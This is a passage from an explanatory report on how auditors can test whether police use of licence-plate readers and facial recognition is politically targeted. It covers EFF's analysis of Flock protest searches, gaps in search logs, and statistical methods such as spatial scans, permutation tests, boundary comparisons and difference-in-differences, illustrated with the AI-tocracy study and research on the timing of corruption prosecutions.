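| Homewood police, Alabama | "PROTEST CASE", "PROTEST INV." | 4 | Protests over the police shooting of Jabari Peoples |
| Delaware State Police | "DxE Protest Suspect Vehicle" and similar | 9 | Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group |
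| US Border Patrol | "Portland Riots" | 3 | Days after No Kings |
| Wichita police, Kansas | "Crime Stoppers Tip of causing harm during protests" | 22 | Threats to protesters |

EFF found searches linked to No Kings, 50501 and Hands Off, all protest movements against the Trump administration. Other searches coincided with a May Day rally, a protest against deportation raids and a protest in support of the pro-Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil. EFF says 19 agencies ran searches linked to No Kings, though its list has 20 names. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have searched for any red vehicle on the road within a certain period.

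Tulsa's police were among the most frequent users, with at least 38 protest searches. Captain Shane Tuell told the Tulsa Flyer that these were investigations of suspected crimes and that the department used the cameras only "reactively", but he was not aware of any arrests at protests that year. The city's public safety commissioner, Laurel Roberts, told a city councillor that it would be normal for police to watch which cars came to a protest and left it, "even if no crime was committed". The log doesn't show which account is right, because officers didn't have to record in the reason field whether they suspected a crime.

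Flock did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment for *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*. The company has presented protests in its marketing as one of many events to monitor. *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (Koebler, 2026) describes a webinar in which a Flock manager demonstrated the company's software using a No Kings protest, fireworks displays, parades and bike races as examples.

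Analyses in 2026 showed how casually police use the system. In data running to March 2026, EFF found that the school police of Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, over half of the force's total. Agencies also searched for cars while vetting job applicants, and 26 agencies ran searches over noise complaints. If officers search for cars over loud music, a search after a scuffle at a march may reflect loose habits rather than hostility to the marchers. An auditor should therefore compare searches around protests with searches around other large crowds, such as those at football matches, as well as comparing protests with each other.

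### What the search logs leave out

EFF classed the reasons for about 20% of the searches it reviewed as vague, such as "investigation" or "suspect". If that share holds for all 12 million searches, outsiders can't determine the purpose of 2.4 million of them. If one in 5,000 of those concerned a protest, that would add 480 protest searches, perhaps doubling the number EFF found.

Officers can also enter false reasons, and publicity gives them a motive to do so. In 2025, a Texas official searched for a woman's car with the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Police called the case a missing-person investigation, but documents EFF obtained showed that deputies had logged evidence of an abortion and consulted prosecutors about charges. As the ACLU points out, the search would never have become public if the official had left out one word. The ACLU also cites a text message in which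 an officer complained of losing access to Flock after someone apparently entered "immigration" as a reason.

Flock's technical fixes rely on the same entries. Its software can block searches whose stated reason is illegal in a state, but EFF notes that an officer can type something vaguer or reuse a legitimate case number. Senator Ron Wyden, who had negotiated such a filter for Oregon, later called the agreement "meaningless". *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes Missouri's new rules, which require officers to state a legitimate purpose and agencies to audit searches monthly. These audits will catch little if auditors take the stated purpose at face value.

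The logs have also become less detailed. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, from the activist site HaveIBeenFlocked, which publishes the logs, quotes an officer who said that from 11 December 2025 the network logs no longer included officers' names, plates or vehicle details. The reason field became a menu of approved reasons. 404 Media also reported that Flock had severely limited the information in its logs. Without plates, an auditor could not tell that Beaumont's six searches concerned two vehicles. Flock announced new auditing controls in August 2026 that help police chiefs find misuse, but they do not restore the missing fields for outsiders.

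An auditor who studies only search logs may miss some uses of the system, because cameras also automatically compare each passing plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one widely used list targets immigrants on behalf of the immigration authorities. Search logs may also leave out entire agencies. HaveIBeenFlocked's *The Spread of Flock Surveillance* identified 5,796 agencies in the logs it had collected, but warns that its map omits any agency that does not appear in a released log.

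None of this evidence shows whether police favoured a party. Most of the causes EFF named are on the left, but there were very large protests against a Republican president in 2025, so even neutral police would have logged more searches related to the left. The table shows a hypothetical case.

| | Left-wing protests | Right-wing protests |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 300 | 10 |
| Protests | 3,000 | 100 |
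| People attending | 6,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Searches per 100 protests | 10 | 10 |
| Searches per 100,000 people | 5 | 20 |

Police appear to target the left if we compare raw counts, neither side if we compare rates per protest, and the right if we compare rates per person. If police search only after a crime, as Tulsa police say they do, the best comparison would be searches per reported crime at a protest.

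Pooling the agencies is also a problem because each one is a separate deployer, and the 50 or so with protest searches are little more than 1% of the 3,900. Testing an allegation against Tulsa requires records of Tulsa's own searches and of the protests there. Its 38 searches might also come from only a few investigations, and so represent only a few decisions.

### Checking a keyword search by hand

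A keyword search makes the same two kinds of error as a camera detector. It returns innocent entries, such as the Wichita searches, which concerned threats to protesters, and it misses protest searches logged as something else. An auditor can estimate both error rates by reading a sample of entries.

The auditor first writes down which searches count, for example "a search for someone because they attended a protest or because of what they did there". Two people then classify the keyword matches independently, without seeing which side each protest was on. They need more than the log, because the reason entered there can be misleading. A North Carolina police department told EFF that its entry "Employment Background" was a "poor choice of words" for a search about a possible breach of a protective order, and only the case file could confirm that explanation.

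If the keywords match 1,000 entries and the readers find that 800 are real protest searches, the precision is 80%. Finding the misses is harder because they are rare. If the readers check 1,000 of the other 12 million entries at random and find no protest searches, the true rate among those entries could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 36,000 misses.

Sampling where misses are likely is more efficient. Suppose 20,000 of the unmatched searches took place near a protest and within two days of it. The readers check 1,000 of these against the case files and find 10 protest searches, which implies about 200 among the 20,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 370. The keywords then found 800 of about 1,000 protest searches, a recall of 80%, or less if they also missed some elsewhere in the log. The ACLU is right that the public can't request the case file for every search.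 An auditor with official access could check a sample of this size, but a reporter probably couldn't.

For a political comparison, the auditor has to estimate the keywords' recall, the share of relevant searches they find, separately for each side. "No Kings" is a distinctive name, but officers might log a rally with no famous name as "crowd" or "event". If the keywords find 80% of searches for one side and 40% for the other, 100 real searches on each side will appear as 80 and 40. Dividing each count by its own recall brings both back to 100, as Sheng and colleagues did with the recall of their camera detector.

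### The minimum dataset

Most logs have one row per use, but an auditor needs one row per decision, including decisions not to use the system. Suppose officers propose facial recognition at 80 of side A's marches and 20 of side B's, and a senior officer approves half of each. The log of uses shows 40 and 10. Without the refusals, an auditor cannot tell that the senior officer treated the sides alike and that the disparity came from the officers who made the proposals. Attempts that Flock's software blocks are refusals of this kind, but according to HaveIBeenFlocked, the company does not log them.

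| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Place, start and end time | Match uses to districts and events |
| Decision (used, refused or withdrawn), with the reason | Find the stage at which a disparity arises |
| Stated criterion, and every unit that met it that day | Reconstruct the eligible set, including units nobody proposed |
| Type of use, software version, decision threshold and watchlist | Detect different settings for different groups |
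| Codes for the proposer, the approver and the case | Separate one officer's habit from a policy, and avoid counting one case many times |
| Number of people or vehicles scanned | Calculate the burden on each side |
| Alerts, actions taken and their results | Separate exposure from flagging and action |
| Time of each entry and any later edits | Detect reasons written after the fact |

When the unit is a person, details about individuals also matter. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) could compare how police treated drivers of different races at similar times and places only because the records included the time and location of each stop and the driver's age and gender.

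The deployer should not record anyone's politics, since a police file of party sympathies would be dangerous in itself. The auditor can instead add election results and a list of protests from independent sources. The deployer can also hide names and plates by replacing each with a code that stays the same across entries. The codes have to depend on a secret key, because otherwise anyone could compute the code for every possible plate and look for matches in the records.

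## Testing for selection by place

Once an auditor has a list of the eligible zones and knows which ones the deployer used, the simplest test for political selection is a regression across those zones. The outcome is whether the deployer used the system in a zone, and the explanatory variables are the zone's political lean and its score on the stated criterion:

log(π / (1 − π)) = α + θ × lean + β × criterion

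Here π is the probability of deployment, lean is side A's share of the vote in percentage points, and the criterion might be a crime score. The coefficient θ measures how deployment varies with politics among zones that have the same crime score. If θ is 0.03 and a zone has a 15% chance of deployment, a zone with the same crime score and 20 points more support for side A has a chance of about 24%. In London, α would have to differ between police command areas, because the hotspot rule ranks each area separately. Any fault in the criterion also affects θ. If crime scores partly reflect past patrols, for example, θ could understate the selection.

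### Why 400 zones may count as 83

Standard software also reports a p-value for θ, which will often be too small. Like repeat visits to one site, neighbouring zones are not independent evidence. They tend to vote alike, and a deployer that uses one zone may use the next for practical reasons, such as where it parks its van. Statisticians call this resemblance between neighbours spatial autocorrelation. As *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) explains, the coefficient estimate still approaches the true value as data accumulate, but the usual standard error is too small because its formula ignores the correlation between errors in different places.

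For example, suppose the 400 zones form 20 neighbourhoods of 20 zones each, political lean is uniform within each neighbourhood, and deployments in any two zones of the same neighbourhood have a correlation of 0.2. The true variance of the estimate is then about 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what the formula gives, and the 400 zones carry as much information as about 83 independent ones. A z-score of 3.0 (p-value 0.3%) shrinks to about 1.4 (p-value about 17%).

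The error can be much larger than this. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly ran regressions in which both variables were spatial noise, meaning random maps whose high and low values come in patches. Even when values within a map were correlated only over modest distances, the significance levels were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Economists now usually correct the standard error directly, according to *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026). But in a later paper, *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly reports that different corrections give markedly different answers. An auditor who uses a correction should therefore choose it, along with the political measure and the period, before seeing the results.

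### Shuffling a map without breaking it up

A permutation test replaces the formula with a simulation. The auditor randomly reassigns the vote shares to zones, recalculates their association with deployment, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces an association as strong as the real one. Simple random shuffling has the same flaw as the formula because it breaks up large blocks of zones that favor one party. The resulting scattered pattern lines up with a cluster of deployments by chance much less often than large blocks do.

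Arthur (2024), in *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data*, shuffles the map and then rearranges it until it is as patchy as the original. The measure of patchiness is Moran's I:

I = Σ dᵢmᵢ / Σ dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the difference between zone i's value and the average for the map, and mᵢ is the mean of the same difference across the zone's neighbours. Values near 0 mean that neighbours are no more alike than distant zones, and values near 1 mean that they are almost identical. Arthur tested the method on statistics from 1820s and 1830s France. Literacy and military desertion had a correlation of 0.41 across the country's departments, with a p-value below 0.1% under plain shuffling. When the shuffled maps were as patchy as the real ones, the p-value was 10.6%. Of the ten pairs of variables in this test, most were significant under plain shuffling but only two under the new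 method.

Arthur recommends the method only when I is below about 0.7, and French literacy exceeded that limit at 0.72. The auditor should calculate I for vote share before relying on the method.

Shuffling political lean also breaks its link with crime, which is a problem if crime affects deployment. Wi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Testing Approaches for Spatial Regression*, deal with this by removing the other variables' effects first. For a deployment audit, their procedure would go as follows:

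1. Predict deployment in each zone from the crime score and any other legitimate reasons, and subtract the prediction from what happened.
2. Measure how these residuals vary with political lean.
3. Slide the whole map of political lean a random distance in a random direction, and measure again where the two maps still overlap.
4. Repeat step 3 several hundred times, adjust for the different sizes of the overlaps, and see where the real result ranks.

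Sliding keeps the party districts intact while breaking any real connection between them and the deployments. In simulations with 100 locations and no true effect, Wi and colleagues found that conventional tests at the 5% level gave false alarms 10% to 20% of the time, even when the assumed form of the spatial correlation was correct. The sliding test's false alarm rate stayed close to 5%, but the test was slightly less likely to detect real effects.

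The simulated outcomes were continuous, but deployment is yes-or-no, so an auditor should first try the test on simulated neutral deployments on the actual map. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the maps have the same general character everywhere, whereas many cities have one party in the centre and another in the suburbs. If the cameras are in the centre too, the city provides something closer to one comparison than to 400, regardless of the shuffling method.

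Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, propose a related placebo test. They replace the explanatory variable with spatial noise, which can have no real effect. If many noise maps predict deployment as well as the vote does, the result for the vote is not evidence of political selection.

### Searching the map for a cluster

A regression averages over the whole city, so it can miss a deployer that concentrates its use of the system in one stronghold and is neutral elsewhere. The spatial scan statistic searches a map for the area where use most exceeds expectation and tests whether chance could explain the excess. Martin Kulldorff introduced it in 1997, and epidemiologists use it to look for clusters of disease.

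The search tries a window, usually a circle or a rectangle, at many positions and sizes on the map. *Sampling for Region-Aggregated Spatial Scan Statistics* (Namjoo, McClelland and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit of n³ distinct circles for n points, which is 64 million for 400 zones.

For each window, the auditor compares two explanations of the data. One is that a single deployment rate, p, applies everywhere. The other is that there is one rate inside the window (p₁) and another outside it (p₂). The log likelihood ratio measures how much better the second explanation fits. Kawashima, Yoneoka and colleagues (2025), in *New Insight of Spatial Scan Statistics via Regression Model*, give a formula for yes-or-no data that one can rearrange as:

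LLR = a ln(p₁/p) + b ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p)) + c ln(p₂/p) + d ln((1 − p₂)/(1 − p))

Here a and b are the numbers of used and unused zones inside the window, and c and d are the corresponding numbers outside it.

Suppose a city has 400 eligible zones and the police used 60 of them, so p is 15%. One window contains 40 zones. At the overall rate it should contain 6 used zones, but it contains 16.

| | Used | Not used | Rate |
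|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the window | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Outside | 44 | 316 | 12.2% |
| Whole city | 60 | 340 | 15% |

The four terms, 15.69, −8.36, −9.01 and 10.16, add up to about 8.5, so the data are roughly 4,800 times as likely under the two best-fitting rates as under the best single rate.

Scattering 60 deployments at random would put 16 or more of them in this window only about once in 27,000 tries, which would be strong evidence if the auditor had chosen the window in advance. But the auditor chose it because it had the highest score, and every map has a highest-scoring window, so the right comparison is with the highest score on maps where the deployer had no favourites. To make such a map, the auditor scatters the 60 deployments at random over the 400 zones, searches every window again, and keeps only the maximum score. If 29 of 999 such maps have a maximum of at least 8.5, the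 p-value is (29 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 3%. If 149 maps reach that score, the p-value is 15%. The auditor cannot work out the p-value from the score of 8.5 alone, because it also depends on how many windows the search tried and how much they overlap.

Random scattering also assumes that every eligible zone had the same chance of deployment. If police reasonably favour the eligible zones with the most crime, the scan will pick out the high-crime part of town. Kawashima and colleagues describe a version of the scan that adds the window to a regression as an explanatory variable, alongside factors such as crime. The auditor can then simulate neutral maps by giving each zone the deployment probability that the regression predicts without the window.

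Even with these adjustments, the scan can raise false alarms because deployments cluster for innocent reasons. Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for Spatial Correlation in the Scan Statistic*, simulated disease counts on a map of New Mexico's counties, with random variation that neighbouring counties partly shared. At a nominal 1% level, the classical scan reported a cluster in as many as 80% of the simulations. With the least shared variation they tried, the rate still reached 7%. They also applied the scan to chickenpox in France, where it found a significant cluster in 109 of 117 four-week periods.

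To correct this, they estimate how much neighbouring areas normally resemble each other and build that resemblance into the simulated maps. This reduced the 109 significant periods to 2 and raised the p-value of a brain cancer cluster in New Mexico from 0.9% to 25%. In simulations, the modified scan still gave more false alarms than it should have, because the strength of the correlation was hard to estimate.

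The remedy is riskier in a political audit. Loh and Zhu estimate normal clustering from data without apparent clusters, and they assume that real clusters are rare. If a police force has targeted one side's districts for years, an auditor who uses data from those years will adjust for that bias as if it were normal clustering. It would be safer to use data from before the alleged targeting began, or from another, undisputed use of the same vans.

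The scan also does not use political data. If half the city leans towards side A, a cluster with an unrelated cause has about an even chance of being in side A's territory. One cluster in a party's stronghold is therefore weak evidence about motive, however small its p-value. It is still useful for identifying the streets for which the auditor should request the refused applications and the officers' reasons.

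### Audits of fairness by location

Computer scientists have used the same statistic to study spatial fairness, meaning that a system's results do not depend on where people are. Saxena, Horn and colleagues argue in *Position* that developers tend to treat location as a neutral technical attribute although it is correlated with race and national origin. Studies of spatial fairness mostly concern what a model decides, not where someone deploys it, but an auditor can use the statistic to test deployment by replacing "approved" or "refused" with "used" or "not used".

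*Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) examined 206,418 decisions on mortgage applications to Bank of America in 2021. The bank approved 62% overall, but the rate was significantly different in 59 cells of a 100 by 50 grid. The most extreme cell was in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. A log likelihood ratio had to exceed 9.6 to be significant at the 0.5% level, so the score of 8.5 from the earlier example would not have been significant at that level on that map.

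Their scan looks for unusually low rates as well as high ones. This would also suit a political audit, since a deployer can favour a party by keeping the cameras out of its districts. But any significant difference counts as "unfair" under their method, and Californian applicants may just have had higher incomes. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up to the mortgage study that addresses this by comparing pairs of areas that are similar in legitimate respects but different in the protected one. A political version would pair zones with similar crime but opposite votes. Lettich and colleagues object that someone has to decide what counts as similar, which can require detailed knowledge of the subject.

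### Comparing the two sides of a political boundary

Two streets on either side of a ward or district line may have the same shops, crime and passers-by but different parties in charge. If the police deploy the system more on one side, the difference in political control is a possible explanation. Economists call this comparison a boundary discontinuity design. *Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2025) distinguishes between pooling all the places close to the line to estimate a single average effect and estimating the effect separately at each point along it. Pooling uses more data, but it can hide targeting limited to one stretch of the line.

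This design tests whether the deployer responds to who governs an area. It is much less suited to testing whether the deployer targets an area's voters, because people who live just across a council boundary from each other usually vote similarly, even when different parties run their councils. If a police force sent its cameras wherever side A's voters lived, the number of cameras might not jump at the boundary.

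The comparison fails if something else changes at the same boundary. *Geographic Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2021) discusses two such problems. People may choose which side to live on, for example to get lower taxes, so the residents differ even over a short distance. Several policies may also change at the same boundary. In London, a borough boundary that is also the edge of a command area would be a poor choice, because the hotspot ranking changes there too.

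The paper's remedy is to measure the gap at the line before the change of interest and subtract it from the gap afterwards. Suppose police use cameras in 9% of the zones on one side of the line and 6% on the other. Side A then wins control of the first council, and the figures become 12% and 5%. The gap has grown from 3 points to 7, so the change of control could account for 4 points. Subtraction removes only differences that stay constant, so a shopping centre that opened just after the election would still distort the result.

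Councils can also influence deployment. If a council asks the police to stay away and the police agree, deployment will differ across the council's border, but the difference will reflect the council's politics at least as much as the deployer's.

The other difficulty is a lack of data. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) uses the border between the Philadelphia and New York television markets to estimate how political advertising affected turnout, and finds that few people live close to it. Borders often run through sparsely populated land, so the analyst has to extrapolate from places further away, which are less comparable. More people live near borders within cities, but deployments are rare, so there may be too few near the border for even a fourfold difference to be statistically significant.

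### When the answer depends on the zones

Every test so far starts from a set of zones, and redrawing them can change the result. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Take a town with four quarters that have equal numbers of voters and eligible sites:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 60% for side A, 8 deployments | 20% for side A, 2 deployments |
| South | 70% for side A, 2 deployments | 40% for side A, 2 deployments |

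An auditor could make the police appear to target either side by choosing where to divide the town. If the auditor divides it into west and east, side A has 65% of the vote in the west, which gets 10 of the 14 deployments, so the police appear to target side A. If the auditor divides it into north and south, side A has only 40% of the vote in the north, which also gets 10 of the 14, so the police appear to target side B.

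When the deployer makes decisions by fixed zones, as London's police do with their hexagons, the auditor should use those zones instead of choosing others. Vote counts still come by ward or polling district, so the auditor has to divide them among the hexagons, usually by assuming that a ward votes the same way throughout. If the scan has to use larger areas, software often represents each one by its central point. Namjoo and colleagues found that this makes clusters harder to locate, and they recommend spreading each area's count over 20 to 50 random points inside it.

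Averaging over many ways of drawing the zones can mislead. Sacharidis and colleagues tested an earlier measure that averages the variation between zones over many grids. Data they had made fair by design scored as less fair than data in which one half of the map had twice as many positive outcomes as the other. The fair data were unevenly spread, so many cells held only a few outcomes, and small samples vary a lot by chance. In the mortgage data, the same measure flagged a cell in Iowa with just five applications, all refused.

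Lettich and colleagues overlaid 40 grids on a simulated Atlanta, with cells from 50 to 1,000 metres wide and five alignments for each width. They planted unfair treatment in thousands of datasets and checked how well a scan found it. In their standard case, a gap of 40 percentage points affecting about 400 people, combining the findings from all the grids detected the problem in 99.8% of datasets and identified 93% of the affected people on average, but only 19% of the people it flagged were affected. Larger cells generally found more of the affected people, while smaller ones located the problem more precisely. An auditor could use coarse or combined grids to establish that selection exists, but should be wary of using them to name particular streets.

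### Density, income and people on the move

Political lean often follows population density or income, and including these in the regression makes the estimate of θ less precise. If density and vote share have a correlation of 0.9, density accounts for 81% of the variation in vote share, leaving only 19% to separate their effects. The standard error of θ is then about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were unrelated, and 400 zones provide only as much information as about 76 would in that case. In practice, the result depends on a few unusual places, such as dense areas that vote for the suburban party. The auditor should list them and check whether one or two determine the answer. In simulations by Wi and colleagues, correlation between variables likewise made the sliding test less able to detect real effects, though its false alarm rate stayed near 5%.

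Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2022), in *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, warn that autocorrelation is often confused with bias. Voting patterns, population density and income all cluster geographically, so any of them can match a map of deployments that also cluster.

All these methods usually take a place's political lean from the votes of its residents. An auditor with data on where visitors come from can estimate the lean of the crowd instead:

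lean of crowd = Σ (share of visitors from ward w × side A's vote share in ward w)

Suppose a shopping street is in a ward where side A gets 30% of the vote. A fifth of the shoppers live in the ward, and the rest come from wards where side A gets 60%. Side A's estimated share of the crowd is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%, so a deployment that seems to fall on side B's territory scans more of side A's supporters than side B's. The estimate assumes that shoppers vote like their neighbours.

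Lettich and colleagues extend this idea and describe each person by the places they regularly visit. Their method keeps the eight grid cells where a person stops on the most days. It then scans combinations of cells, such as one with a place of worship and one with a discount supermarket, to see whether the people who share a combination get different results from everyone else. Crowding alone is not evidence of unfairness, because the method tests only for differences in treatment.

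In a political audit, this could reveal that a deployer covers both the square where a movement rallies and the station its supporters use, even if neither place stands out alone. So far, Lettich and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated people. Applying it to real people would require records of individual movements, and anyone with access to those records could work out who attends which party's meetings.

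## Testing for selection by time

Side A's districts may still differ from side B's in some way that nobody recorded, even if an auditor matches them carefully. Comparing a district with itself at different times avoids much of this problem, because its politics can change overnight while its streets, population density and income barely change within a few months. If police start scanning a town square every week just after the council changes hands, the shops around the square can't be the reason, since they were there before the scans began.

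An event study lines up the records around a political event, such as an election, a protest or a change of government. The auditor calculates the rate of use in each week or month before and after the event, then subtracts from each rate the one for the last period before the event. If use was flat and then jumped, the deployer may have responded to the event. If use was already climbing and continued at the same pace, the event probably made no difference. A jump shortly before an election is more ambiguous, because the deployer knew the date and may have acted early.

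An event study of one group of districts can't separate the political event from anything else that happened at the same time, such as the arrival of new equipment.

### Subtracting the change elsewhere

Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group over the same period. Suppose a new national government takes office, and the police use a system at these rates per 100 zones:

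| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition districts | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Aligned districts | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The estimate is 8 − 2 = 6 extra uses per 100 zones in opposition districts. Anything that raised use equally everywhere, such as a larger fleet of vans, cancels out. So does any constant difference between the groups, as in the before-and-after comparison at a council boundary.

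Chance could easily produce this result if each group had only 100 zones. If the police picked zones independently each time, the standard error would be about 6.6, which is larger than the estimate. With 1,000 zones in each group, the standard error would be about 2.1 and the p-value about 0.4%.

The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that the average gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the event, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains. In the example, use in opposition districts would also have risen from 10 to 12 without the change of government. An auditor can check whether the gap was constant in earlier periods. Suppose use in aligned districts was 10 in each of the three quarters before the change, while use in opposition districts was 6, 8 and then 10. The gap was already changing by 2 a quarter, so opposition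 use would probably have exceeded aligned use by 2 anyway, and only 4 of the 6 extra uses need another explanation. *Beyond Parallel Trends* develops this kind of projection formally. The projection assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, which may also be wrong.

A constant gap in the past makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that nobody can test it directly when the event reaches every affected unit at once, as a change of national government does. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which uses the method to study an AI coding tool, recommends choosing a comparison group that was similar to the affected group before the event.

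As a further check, the auditor can run a placebo test in time, pretending that the government changed on some earlier date and repeating the analysis using only data from before the real change. If 5 of 40 placebo dates produce an estimate of at least 6 in either direction, the p-value, calculated as for the spatial scan, is about 15%. That would be weak evidence of a political response, even if the standard formula gave a much smaller p-value.

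### Unrest and police purchases in China

In the most detailed study of the timing of political uses of AI, *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with public security agencies. One of these, with a police department in Heilongjiang, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

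Their main regression compares prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, from quarter to quarter:

purchases in the next quarter = β × unrest + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes constant differences between places, and the quarter effect removes changes common to the whole country. The estimate therefore measures whether a prefecture bought more than usual after it had more unrest than usual. A one standard deviation increase in unrest was followed by an increase in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations. By the paper's summary statistics, that is roughly 18 extra events followed by 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Eighteen extra events is a major outbreak, since the average prefecture had 2.4 a quarter.

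The timing suggests that the police were responding to unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher before and during the quarter of the unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it, and then fell back.

Some other local change, such as a factory closure, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, something that affects unrest but is assumed to affect purchases only through unrest. Bad weather can prevent a protest only on a day when people might otherwise have held one, so the researchers combined 18 local weather measures with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm then selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

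With this method the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the estimate depends on how the algorithm randomly splits the data, and the median across 100 splits was 0.24. The true response is therefore probably closer to the original 0.20 than to 0.38. Weather measures on their own did not predict purchases, which supports the assumption that weather affected purchases only through unrest. Controlling for local income and government revenue, both of which bad weather might affect, made no difference.

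Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested if weather that favours protest had less effect on unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of public security AI reduced this effect by about a quarter, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to about half. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and cameras reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference.

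They also ran placebo tests. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly weaken the link between weather and unrest, so the result is unlikely to reflect a general enthusiasm for technology. Past unrest did not weaken the link either, which counts against the possibility that earlier protests had died out on their own or provoked other forms of repression.

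### Political control or public order

Police who buy facial recognition after a riot may want to suppress the government's opponents or to prevent another riot. Beraja and colleagues call these purchases "politically motivated" for brevity, but acknowledge in a footnote that they did not observe the motive.

Some of their evidence points to political control. Police bought more cameras after protests, but also after demands and threats, which include calls for a change of leader and threats of a boycott. A police force concerned only with violence would have little reason to buy cameras in response to a demand. But demands may tend to come in the same months as street protests, in which case the police could have been reacting to the protests.

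Either motive could explain the extra cameras and desk officers. Either could also explain the response to unrest that the weather made more likely, because a police force worried about broken windows would respond to that unrest too.

As with the Flock searches, a comparison with non-political disorder or crime, such as football riots or a rise in burglary, would help to settle the question. The main regressions control for income, population, government revenue and past purchases, but not for crime. They also don't separate protests by cause, so they can't show whether the police responded more to some causes than to others. Nor does a contract show where the police pointed the system they bought.

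*AI-tocracy* is good evidence that AI purchases follow political activity, but it does not rule out public order as the reason. In a country with competing parties, an auditor could go further by comparing deployments after one side's protests with deployments after the other's, among protests with similar numbers of injuries and arrests.

### Corruption charges around elections

Research on US corruption prosecutions tests directly for political timing. It does not involve AI, but prosecutors, like deployers, have wide discretion over whom to act against and when. A US attorney appointed by the president leads federal prosecutions in each of 94 districts. In *Tipping the Scales?*, Nyhan and Rehavi (2018) asked whether US attorneys' offices time corruption charges to suit the president's party.

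The researchers could see only the cases that prosecutors filed, much as an auditor with a log of uses can't see the refusals. They got around this by focusing on Election Day. The political value of charging an opponent drops suddenly when the polls close, but the number of cases ready to file should change only gradually from week to week.

Justice Department records from 1993 to 2008 covered 2,544 defendants but left out their names. Nyhan and Rehavi identified 1,931 of them from court files, and news reports or public documents linked 489 of those to a party. Among these defendants, 70% of those from the opposition who were charged within 24 weeks of an election were charged before the vote, compared with 55% of those from the president's party. The comparison with the president's party matters because filings against both parties were more common before elections.

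A second test checked for a sudden drop in the rate of new cases at Election Day. The rate for opposition defendants fell by about 80%, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 95%. The estimated change for the president's party was close to zero, but that estimate was nearly as imprecise.

The placebo tests are more convincing. Nyhan and Rehavi found no significant drop for defendants without a known party, or for opposition defendants in early November of years without an election. Both results are precise enough to rule out an 80% drop, so neither the season nor a general habit of filing before elections can explain the pattern.

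The records also include the date each case reached the prosecutors. Opposition cases filed just before an election had waited less time than those filed just after, while cases against the president's party showed no such difference. This suggests that prosecutors hurried to file opposition cases before elections. The police or the FBI might instead have sent stronger cases against the opposition as the vote approached, but the estimates were similar without the 86 partisan cases that arrived within 12 weeks of an election.

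An auditor can apply the same design to an AI system's log if the eligible set does not also change on Election Day. That assumption is reasonable for crime hotspots but false for campaign rallies, which stop when voting ends, so even a neutral police force's scans of rallies would drop suddenly. For rallies, the auditor should instead compare the share of each side's events that police scanned before the vote.

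The test of waiting times also applies if the log records both when someone proposed each deployment and when it took place. On a platform, the waiting time is the time between a user's report and the moderators' response. If moderators normally take ten hours to act on reports about either side's accounts, but take two hours for reports about side A's in the week before an election, they have changed their priorities, even if they eventually remove the same posts.

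Nyhan and Rehavi also followed prosecutors' careers. Of the 94 assistant prosecutors whose pre-election charges leaned towards the opposition, 10 later became US attorneys, compared with 2 of the 64 who leaned the other way. The numbers are small and don't show that the charges led to the promotions, but they suggest an incentive that could operate without any orders from above. An auditor could look for a similar pattern using the proposer and approver codes in the minimum dataset.

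### When the governor and the president share a party

Davis and White (2019), in *Is justice blind?*, used a slower political change. They counted federal corruption convictions in every US state from 1976 to 2015 and compared years when the governor and the president who had appointed the US attorneys were from the same party with years when they were not. As in the Chinese study, their regression controlled for constant differences between states and changes common to the whole country.

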